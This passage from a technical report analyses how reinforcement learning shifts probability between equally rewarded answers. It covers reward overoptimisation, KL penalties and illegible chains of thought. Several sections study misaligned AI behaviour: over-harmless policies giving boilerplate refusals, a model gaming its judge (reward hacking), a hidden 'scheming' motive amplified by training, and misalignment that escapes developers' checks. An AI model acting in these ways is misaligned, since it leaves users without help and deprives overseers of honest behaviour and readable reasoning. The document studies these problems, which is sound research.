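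These are large gains, averaged over five seeds. The 43.9% for causal graphs is also the highest result in a separate test of 15 combinations of group size and ε, where the lowest was 17.6%. Recovery varied erratically across these settings. At ε = 0.2, it fell to 25.6% for groups of 32 and rose again to 42.2% for groups of 64. The method beat GRPO at every setting, but the size of its advantage depends on group size and ε, which are hard to choose in advance.

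In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. Spreading probability across outcomes can help find more high-reward ones.

The method works only when outcomes recur within a group. If every answer to a maths problem is worded differently and counts as a separate outcome, each has a share of 1/n, so the method multiplies all rewards by the same factor and the result is ordinary GRPO. The method also doesn't help a correct outcome that is missing from the group. It does not apply directly to algorithms such as PPO that learn from value estimates.

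### Choosing a target

When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the proportional target is the same as the uniform one. With graded rewards, it gives some probability to worse answers by design. If answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the target gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. If there are 100 mediocre answers with a reward of 0.1 and one excellent answer with a reward of 1, the excellent answer gets only about 9%. The target also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves an ordinary policy gradient unchanged, but it would change the target for A, B and C to about 40%, 38% and 22%. Proportionality therefore makes sense only when zero reward means an answer is worthless and twice the reward means it is worth producing twice as often.

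Preserving the reference policy's odds between correct answers suits a developer who wants training to change only accuracy. It also preserves any preference the reference policy had for one solution, even if that solution was just more frequent in the pre-training text. This is why the KL penalty worked so well in meal planning, where the starting model already used many combinations of ingredients. In equation solving, the starting model had little variety to preserve.

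A uniform target removes that inherited preference, but the resulting probabilities depend on which answers the checker treats as distinct. If it counts proof A in two notations as two solutions and proof B as one, an even split gives proof A two thirds of the probability. If it ignores notation, each proof gets half.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this dependence by treating a factor d of n and its partner n/d as the same choice in the Python task. At level 2, replay's advantage over Dr. GRPO in the number of distinct solutions among eight answers fell from 0.43 to 0.08. At level 3 it fell from 0.42 to zero. Much of the extra variety in these runs therefore consisted of returning the other factor in a pair. With differently worded prompts, advantages of 0.56 and 0.50 remained, so the choice of rule does not always erase the gain.

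An even split also treats all accepted solutions as equally good. A plan that passes every check can still cost more or carry more risk than another, and a uniform target makes that worse plan more likely if the policy rarely produced it before. A developer who knows about such differences can include them in the reward, so that the answers no longer receive the same reward.

Variety among correct answers is most useful in practice when conditions may change after training. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers from a model, removed one option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the four still worked. Compared with Dr. GRPO, replay raised the chance that at least one did by 19.7 percentage points in graph colouring and 9.8 points in meal planning, but by only 0.1 points in equation solving, where it had preserved almost no variety.

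## How is it related to reward overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the measured reward while the quality the developers want falls. The measured reward, which may come from a test suite or a reward model, is a proxy for a true reward that developers can rarely measure at every step. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from the training of an early Anthropic assistant. Policies that had optimised too hard for harmlessness answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advice to seek therapy.

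The usual explanation for overoptimisation is that the proxy reward scores some bad answers above good ones. Drift can lower the true reward even when the proxy gives the good and the bad answer the same score.

### Overoptimisation through drift alone

Suppose answers A and B in the running example both pass the tests, but only B is correct. A might be a program that handles every tested input and fails on an untested one. The proxy reward is then the probability of A or B, and the true reward is the probability of B alone. Training that moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) raises the proxy reward from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers the true reward from 0.30 to 0.20. A reward-tilted reference with the same proxy reward would have a true reward of about 0.36. A and B receive the same reward from the tests, so the whole difference between 0.36 and 0.20 is due to drift.

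The exact softmax gradient produces the full pattern of overoptimisation. Under this gradient, when two answers have equal reward, the likelier one gains probability relative to the other. The table compares the true reward along the gradient's path with the true reward of the tilted reference.

| Proxy reward | Only B correct: softmax | Only B correct: tilted | Only A correct: softmax | Only A correct: tilted |
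|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (start) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

If only B is correct, the true reward rises slightly and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The same drift raises the true reward if only A is correct.

The tilted columns never fall, and this holds for any pass-or-fail proxy whose passing answers are better on average than its failing ones. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average true rewards of the reference policy's passing and failing answers to a prompt, and P the proxy reward. The tilted reference has a true reward of

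P · m₁ + (1 − P) · m₀,

which rises with P whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. On such a prompt, the true reward can fall while the pass rate rises only if the policy has drifted. An average over many prompts can also fall without drift, because on some of them the passing answers may be the worse ones.

Drift does not have to lower the average true reward either. Suppose many prompts resemble this one, and the likelier passing answer is the correct one for a fraction h of them. A policy that collapses completely onto the likelier answer has an average true reward of h, while the filtered model, which only discards failing answers, has 0.375 + 0.25h. Collapse is better when h is above one half. Drift therefore lowers the average only if the model's most common passing answers are wrong more often than not, which could happen if the model habitually makes a mistake that the tests miss.

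### When ties and mistakes in the proxy matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in a proxy reward by how they affect the growth of true reward. Its theory covers softmax policies trained on a single prompt with exact gradients, which includes the running example.

| Error in the proxy | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong reward, but below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
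| Wrong reward for an answer the initial policy rarely gives | Negligible |
| Low reward for a mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one | Can speed up the increase |
| Middling reward for a bad answer that is likelier than the best one | Can slow the increase |
| Higher reward for a bad answer than for the best one | Can lead to a high proxy reward with poor true performance |

In the last two rows, the bad answer's proxy reward is either strictly below or strictly above the best answer's. The tie between A and B is the boundary between these cases. Because A starts out more likely, the softmax gradient permanently moves the policy towards A, much as it would if A had scored higher on the tests. If B had started at 0.5 and A at 0.3, the policy would have ended at B, even with the same error in the tests.

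If a stricter test suite gave A a slightly lower reward than B, B would eventually become the more likely answer, as in the earlier example with unequal rewards. But A's probability could rise relative to B's at first, and a short training run could end before this reversed.

The paper's main theorem is about this kind of delay, which occurs when a mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one and so gains probability first. The delay grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability, x, shrinks. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward avoids the delay. The proof shows that training takes at least on the order of x^(−14/13) with correct rewards and at most on the order of 1/x with the error. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed speed-up is less than threefold even when x is one in a million, so the theorem is stronger evidence that such errors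 can speed up training than that the speed-up is large.

Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. Some pairs of constraints had the opposite result. The all-or-nothing reward gives half-right answers the same score as wrong ones, so adding ties to a proxy can sometimes improve training.

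Standard tests of reward models do not measure how the effect of a tie depends on the policy. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer a strictly higher score, so it counts the tie between A and B as an error whichever answer the policy is more likely to give. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores errors when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. A and B both score above the average, so this version also counts their tie as an error in either case. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

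### How the true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, and tracked the policy's gold score.

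With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the advantage and the penalty coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting their derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

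Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is weak evidence about its cause.

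### Best-of-n as a comparison without drift

Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so drift in these experiments means a change in the relative odds of answers with almost the same score. Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers.

To see why, let F(ρ) be the chance that an answer from the reference policy earns at most ρ, and F⁻(ρ) the chance that it earns less than ρ. The highest reward among n answers is ρ with probability F(ρ)ⁿ − F⁻(ρ)ⁿ. If every answer has a unique reward, this is also the probability of the answer that earns ρ, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove. If several answers can earn ρ, the drawn answers that share the top reward are independent samples from that equal-reward class. Picking one of them at random gives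 answer y with probability

[ π₀(y)/P₀(ρ) ] · [ F(ρ)ⁿ − F⁻(ρ)ⁿ ], where ρ = r(y)

and P₀(ρ) is the reference policy's total probability on the class. For A and B, everything except π₀(y) is the same, so their odds stay at 5:3. A rule that broke ties in favour of the shorter answer would change them. For continuous rewards, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the ratio of best-of-n to reference probabilities depends only on the reward, so answers with nearly equal scores also keep nearly the same odds.

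In the running example, when only B is correct, best-of-n has a true reward of 0.375 · (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which rises with n. In the experiments, however, the best-of-n gold scores fell at large n. Errors in the proxy must have caused that fall, so overoptimisation doesn't require drift.

### The square root of the KL divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They explain this with a series expansion, which assumes that training changes the policy by only a small amount δ. The KL divergence then grows with δ², because it is at its minimum of zero when δ is zero. The reward grows linearly with δ, unless the initial policy is already at a maximum or minimum of the reward.

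For a tilted reference with a large β, the gain in average reward is about σ²/β and the KL divergence about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ σ · √( 2 · KL ).

In the running example, σ is 0.4. Raising the proxy reward from 0.80 to 0.90 by tilting takes 0.037 nats. The formula predicts a gain of 0.108 for that many nats, while the actual gain is 0.10.

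Bai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning in the linear range may act much like selection among the initial policy's own answers. But reward can also rise linearly with √KL when there is drift. If reward-driven change and drift both grow in proportion to δ, their contributions to the KL divergence grow with δ², so drift lowers the slope but keeps the line straight. In the running example, drift increases the trained policy's KL divergence from 0.094 to 0.154 nats, which reduces the reward per unit of √KL by 22%.

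They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove such a limit for a model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed. For a policy with KL divergence K and a gain of Δ over the reference policy's average reward μ, a standard inequality gives, for any t > 0,

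t · Δ ≤ K + ln E₀[ exp( t·(R − μ) ) ] ≤ K + t²σ²/2,

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy and R the reward of its answer. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives Δ ≤ σ·√(2K).

### Does drift explain the extra divergence of reinforcement learning?

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They computed the best-of-n divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper limit, so correcting it could only widen the gap between the two methods. In the running example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.22 nats, however large n is.

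The researchers warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. They note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and that changes of this kind, which this report calls drift, increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. A natural hypothesis is that drift accounts for part of the extra divergence, but they did not test it.

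Drift could be large enough to matter. Suppose a policy has collapsed onto a single answer of 200 tokens, each of which had a probability of 0.6 under the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 102 nats. Suppose also that the answer's proxy score is in the top 1% of the reference policy's answers. A policy that gave only those top answers, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of 4.6 nats. The other 98 nats come from collapsing onto one answer within that group.

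Some published results fit the hypothesis. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that reinforcement learning reached at a given divergence, as expected if the penalty removed changes that did not help the score. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas a random walk caused by sampling noise alone would make it grow in proportion to the number of steps. So if drift contributes much to the divergence, it probably comes from a consistent push, such as the feedback that favours likelier answers or the effects of shared weights.

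Another possible cause is uneven progress across prompts. If scores are normally distributed, raising the average score by two standard deviations on each of two prompts takes at least 2 nats per prompt. Raising it by four standard deviations on one prompt and not at all on the other gives the same average gain but takes an average of at least 4 nats per prompt.

Whatever its cause, the extra divergence did little harm in these experiments. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had fairly similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning scored lower than best-of-n at first but later reached a higher peak. If the drift had mostly favoured worse answers, reinforcement learning's gold score would have stayed below that of best-of-n. A direct test would match answers from the two methods by prompt and proxy score, then compare their gold scores and relative probabilities.

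### Do KL penalties prevent overoptimisation?

A KL penalty can prevent the overoptimisation that drift causes, if training reaches the optimum. With β = 0.5, the policy in the running example settles at the tilted reference, where the true reward is 0.36 if only B is correct. The penalty is less effective against errors in the proxy, because the policy still maximises the flawed score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage without correcting the proxy.

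Experiments by Gao and colleagues support this view. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Some penalties are also too weak to have much effect. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 with divergences typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought it might be unnecessary.

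Even a strong penalty can fail if a few answers have extremely large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers earns a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains about 1 point of proxy reward at a divergence of 0.006 nats from the reference. If one answer in a trillion earns a million, the same gain takes about 0.00001 nats. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can therefore reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference and doing no better in true reward.

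When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty does raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would add only about 0.02 to the average reward at a divergence of 13 nats, so the search did not find a way to gain much reward with little divergence. A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails. Pass-or-fail tests are bounded, but a policy trained on them can still drift between A and B.

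Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward gradient. They argue that policies often exploit a proxy at sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in its score. In one run, a small model learned to fool the language model judging its maths answers, and the length of the gradient rose as the true reward collapsed. The new penalty prevented this and outperformed a KL penalty in experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and judges. The theory assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have. The penalty would probably do little against drift. In the running example, an even split between A and B has a smaller gradient than an uneven one at the same accuracy, but the difference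 shrinks with the square of the error rate.

If developers do limit the KL divergence, the right limit depends on how much preference data trained the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive a second bound on the true gain,

Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · ln(1 + 2pM) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend a divergence of about ln(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. To test the resulting scaling law, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

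They optimised the policy by best-of-n and by tilting, neither of which causes drift. A reinforcement-learning run with the same limit on divergence could gain less reward. If drift made up 39% of its divergence, as in the running example, a limit of 10 nats would leave about 6 nats for changes that raise the reward, and the largest possible gain under the square-root bound would be 22% smaller.

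## Can it change traits that nobody meant to train?

In the overoptimisation example, a faulty program and a correct one passed the same tests, and the one that was already more likely became even more so. Two motives can also earn the same reward, for example when a wish to help the user and a wish for high reward lead to the same code. Which motive grows may then depend on how common each was at the start and, in some cases, on which early samples the model happened to draw.

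### A toy model of motives

Geodesic turns this argument into a toy model with two outcomes, success and failure, and three "cognitive patterns" representing competing motives or drives. The ineffective pattern usually fails. The aligned pattern usually succeeds, both on the training task and outside it. The misaligned pattern succeeds as often as the aligned one in training but behaves differently elsewhere. A softmax over logits sets each pattern's share, and training adjusts the logits to raise the success rate on the training task. A pattern's average reward is its success rate on that task, so the earlier softmax equation still applies, with shares in place of answer probabilities.

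Suppose the ineffective pattern succeeds 10% of the time and the aligned one 90% of the time, both in training and elsewhere, while the misaligned one succeeds 90% of the time in training and 10% elsewhere. The ineffective pattern starts with a share of 0.80. The other two start with 0.12 and 0.08, and either one may have the larger share. The table compares the start with the point at which the ineffective pattern's share has fallen to 0.01.

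| Larger initial share | Policy | Aligned | Misaligned | Success in training | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Start | 0.12 | 0.08 | 26% | 20% |
| Aligned | Odds kept at 3:2 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 89% | 58% |
| Aligned | Softmax gradient | 0.89 | 0.10 | 89% | 81% |
| Misaligned | Start | 0.08 | 0.12 | 26% | 16% |
| Misaligned | Odds kept at 2:3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 89% | 42% |
| Misaligned | Softmax gradient | 0.10 | 0.89 | 89% | 18% |

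The two softmax runs have the same success rate at every step of training, because swapping the aligned and misaligned labels doesn't affect the reward. Outside training, they end up 63 percentage points apart, whereas without drift the gap would be 16 points. In Geodesic's simulations, three runs with different initial splits also look alike in training, but only the one that starts with more aligned than misaligned cognition does well outside it.

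Early samples matter less here than they do for visible actions. If pattern k has share w(k) and produces output a with probability P(a|k), a sample of a changes the pattern's logit in proportion to

w(k) · ( P(a|k)/π(a) − 1 ),

multiplied by the sample's advantage. The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same P(a|k) in training, so the gap between their logits changes in proportion to the difference between their shares. If the shares are equal, no sample can separate them. If one is ahead, successes and failures both widen its lead. Chance can therefore choose between two motives in this model only if they lead to different text, for example because the model writes about its motive before it answers.

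The tie may also be inexact. Geodesic notes that a scheming motive, which only imitates the honest one, may sometimes defect during training. The honest motive would then account for the rewarded behaviour slightly better and could grow even from a much smaller starting share. But a small disadvantage takes effect slowly. If the misaligned pattern in the example starts ahead and succeeds 88% of the time in training, two percentage points less than the aligned one, its odds over the aligned pattern still rise from 1.5 to about 4.6, and start to fall only when the ineffective pattern's share is near 1%.

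Geodesic cautions that its toy models prove nothing about language models. This matters here because a real network has no separate logit for each motive, and the same weights may serve several motives. The post also proposes a more direct test. Researchers would fine-tune a model to show a harmless trait in a chosen share of its answers, train it on a task where the trait doesn't affect the reward, and measure how the final share depends on the initial one.

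### Selection between policies in language models

As evidence from language models, Geodesic cites *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, in which Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues trained a mixture of two policies called Alice and Bob. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite, and each response begins with the policy's name. After fine-tuning on 1,500 such transcripts, the one-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B began about half its responses with each name.

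The researchers then ran GRPO on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Alice's share rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The original Gemma model had scored 65.1%, so the mixture had kept most of its ability to answer. A 27-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern: accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under one label and fell from 44% to zero under the other.

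The effect also appeared without the artificial labels. In another version, Alice answered only science questions and Bob answered only reading-comprehension questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on the science questions from 37% to zero.

A version with no names is closer to an unintended change of style. One policy reasons in English and answers correctly under label A, and the other reasons in Chinese and answers correctly under label B. Each refuses under the other label. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a mixture of the two policies under label B only, with a reward based on the final answer, regardless of language.

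| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning under label B (trained) | 42% | 97% |
| Correct answers under label B | 38% | 87% |
| Chinese reasoning under label A (untrained) | 40% | 95% |
| Correct answers under label A | 55% | 11% |

Under label B, Chinese spread by indirect selection, in which a trait grows because it helps to earn reward. The shared weights carried the same change over to label A, where there was no reward, so there it is drift. The run included a KL penalty (β = 0.04) but used only prompts with label B, so the penalty did not keep the answers under label A from changing.

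These experiments show that selection on one set of prompts also affected behaviour on another. They don't test what happens between policies that earn equal reward, because the reward on the training prompts clearly favoured one of the two. Another experiment in the paper does include a tie. Its three policies answer questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning transcripts, respectively. Training on questions labelled 2025 then rewarded the second and third policies equally.

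Afterwards, the 2025 policy had a share of 81%. If the 2026 policy had taken the remaining 19%, the odds of the 2025 policy over the 2026 policy would have risen only from 3:1 to about 4.3:1. But following the exact softmax gradient from the transcript shares also leads to a point where the 2025 policy has 82%, the 2026 policy 7% and the 2024 policy 11%, which makes those odds almost 12:1. The 81% is therefore consistent with both weak and strong amplification. A second round of training, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 policy to 96%, so a later difference in reward could reverse the earlier result.

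### The goblin habit

A trait spread to unrewarded prompts by accident in a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4 the habit was stronger and was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions of goblins were almost 80 times as common under that personality as elsewhere.

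OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Within that personality, the reward favoured the habit, although nobody had intended it to, so the habit was not drift.

The habit also grew where that reward did not apply. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Shared weights would produce this pattern. If training adds the same amount δ to a rare word's logit with and without the prompt, it multiplies the word's probability by about exp(δ) in both cases, so the absolute rise is much smaller where the word was much rarer to begin with.

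Later training could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of these outputs become data for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model uses the words even more readily. In the fine-tuning step, the model directly imitates its training data, which for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

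OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppresses these mentions.

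The case is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the setting in which developers reward it, but it is less clear evidence of drift. The evidence for transfer is the parallel rise, and OpenAI reports no matching run without the Nerdy reward. Other rewards may also have favoured playful language somewhat. We can learn little about ties from this case, because the growth started with a reward for one way of writing over another.

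### Changes in chains of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer. RLVR usually scores only the answer, so the wording of the reasoning can change as long as the answer stays right. Researchers care about this because they hope to detect bad intentions by reading the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning from Claude models was more legible.

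Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that RLVR sets no limit on language drift, which they define as KL(P‖π) averaged over prompts, where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers and π is the model's. A model can move arbitrarily far from P without losing reward. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed body of text. The proof for RLVR covers every sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real optimiser would follow, so it shows that unlimited drift is possible but not that training tends to cause it.

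Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on language drift caps the achievable reward. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the theorem has less to do with readable reasoning than it seems. Suppose the reference policy in the running example represents human language. A policy that keeps the ratio of A to B at 5:3 and lowers the probability of C to 0.001 then has a language drift of 0.88 nats, all of it from making a wrong answer rarer. The drift grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model gives the right answer after reasoning that humans would connect to a wrong one, the meaning of the reasoning has changed. Their experiments don't test this theorem.

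They do test whether RLVR makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained three small base models, which had only been pre-trained, on the maths problems of GSM8K with five seeds per method. They cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other models guess the answer it led to, without seeing the question. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model and method did the guessing. The table's last two columns give the area between the two methods' legibility curves at similar accuracy. Negative numbers mean the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR.

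| Base model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The first accuracy column counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often invented more questions after answering. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when the task is new to it, and that the direction of the drift differs from run to run.

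Both conclusions go somewhat beyond the data. Only one of the three models is an exception, and it differs from the others in more than its initial accuracy. The comparison is also between two training methods rather than a model before and after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions may have made those models easier to follow, and the shared solutions would keep sibling runs similar.

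*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports that nonsense words accumulated in small models distilled from R1 as they were trained with GRPO, while accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose. This happened when the experimenters sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and added an entropy bonus. With a temperature of 1.3 or no bonus, little or no nonsense appeared. Some words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", came up in several runs with different seeds, which suggests a systematic effect and not just sampling noise.

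The entropy bonus rewards unpredictable text, so it accounts for some of the nonsense in those runs. A longer run on about 64,000 harder maths problems is a clearer case of drift because it had no bonus. The model still learned to insert nonsense words while continuing to answer correctly, and it did so even when sampled at a temperature of 1. This probably happened because high temperatures put improbable words into the training samples. When such a sample ends in the right answer, GRPO raises the probability of everything in it, including the nonsense.

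In another experiment, a term added to the objective rewarded the model for moving away from the reference policy. The model solved the problem normally and then repeated punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens. This isn't drift, because the added term rewarded the change.

### Drift or indirect selection?

Odd wording counts as drift only if it doesn't help the model answer. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suggests that it might help, because certain words could put a model into a useful mode of thinking. Two results reported by Sullivan and Koller seem to support this. Jose found that deleting the illegible passages lowered performance considerably, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1 saw performance fall slightly when they added a reward for keeping to one language.

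Neither result shows why the wording spread. A model can come to rely on words that appeared for another reason, and deleting them would then do harm. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* predicts that nonsense first appears without a function, and that the model gradually learns to use some of it because it is already there. In that case, selection preserves a trait that drift introduced.

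Researchers could separate the two by checking, before training, whether answers with the trait are correct more often than answers without it. The covariance baseline for traits relies on the same comparison. In a forum post on the same findings, Jose thinks reinforcement learning probably produces illegible reasoning that is meaningful but perhaps not much more effective than legible reasoning. If the two kinds of reasoning are equally effective, the choice between them is another tie.

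Claude's legible reasoning does not establish that reasoning stays readable unless something disturbs it, although some people cite it as evidence for this. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* objects that Anthropic has clearly put optimisation pressure on its models' chains of thought during training. If so, the Claude models show that developers can keep reasoning legible, but not that it stays legible when the reward does not depend on it.

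### Could drift produce misaligned goals?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a broader worry, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. The modifications include changes to a system's long-term memory as well as training, so "drift" covers more here than changes in answer probabilities.

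Clymer and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with entropy. Alignment is a very specific configuration, so random changes should lead away from it. But they point out that misalignment has to stay hidden to survive the developers' checks, and hidden misalignment is also a very specific configuration. The argument therefore needs some difference between the two, for example that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. As far as they know, nobody has tested this.

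They also simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect it. Alignment declined only logarithmically with the number of selection steps, because the checks removed the fastest drifters first. Misalignment built up much faster when the simulation started with fewer slow drifters. The pace therefore depends on how drift rates are distributed among agents, which nobody has measured in real systems.

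The evidence from language models is mixed. R1-Zero had no training in harmlessness or honesty, but its reasoning appeared mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned two models and gave them dilemmas between following the law and protecting themselves. Llama-70B hardly changed, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either inaccurate or unproblematic.

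A commenter on the post argues instead that if drift damages fine-tuning, it should by default push a model back towards its base model's behaviour, which would probably bring some incoherent bad behaviour but no new goals. The commenter attributes any coherent bad behaviour from reinforcement learning on task completion to training on the wrong objective, not to drift.

This is a strong reply to the entropy analogy, which treats drift as random damage, but a weaker one to Geodesic's argument, in which training amplifies a motive the model already has and needs no new goal. However, the same amplification can also favor an aligned motive over a misaligned one. In the toy model, suppose the aligned pattern starts at 0.19 and the misaligned one at 0.01. By the time the ineffective pattern has fallen to 0.01, the misaligned one has a share of about 0.3%, compared with 5% without drift.

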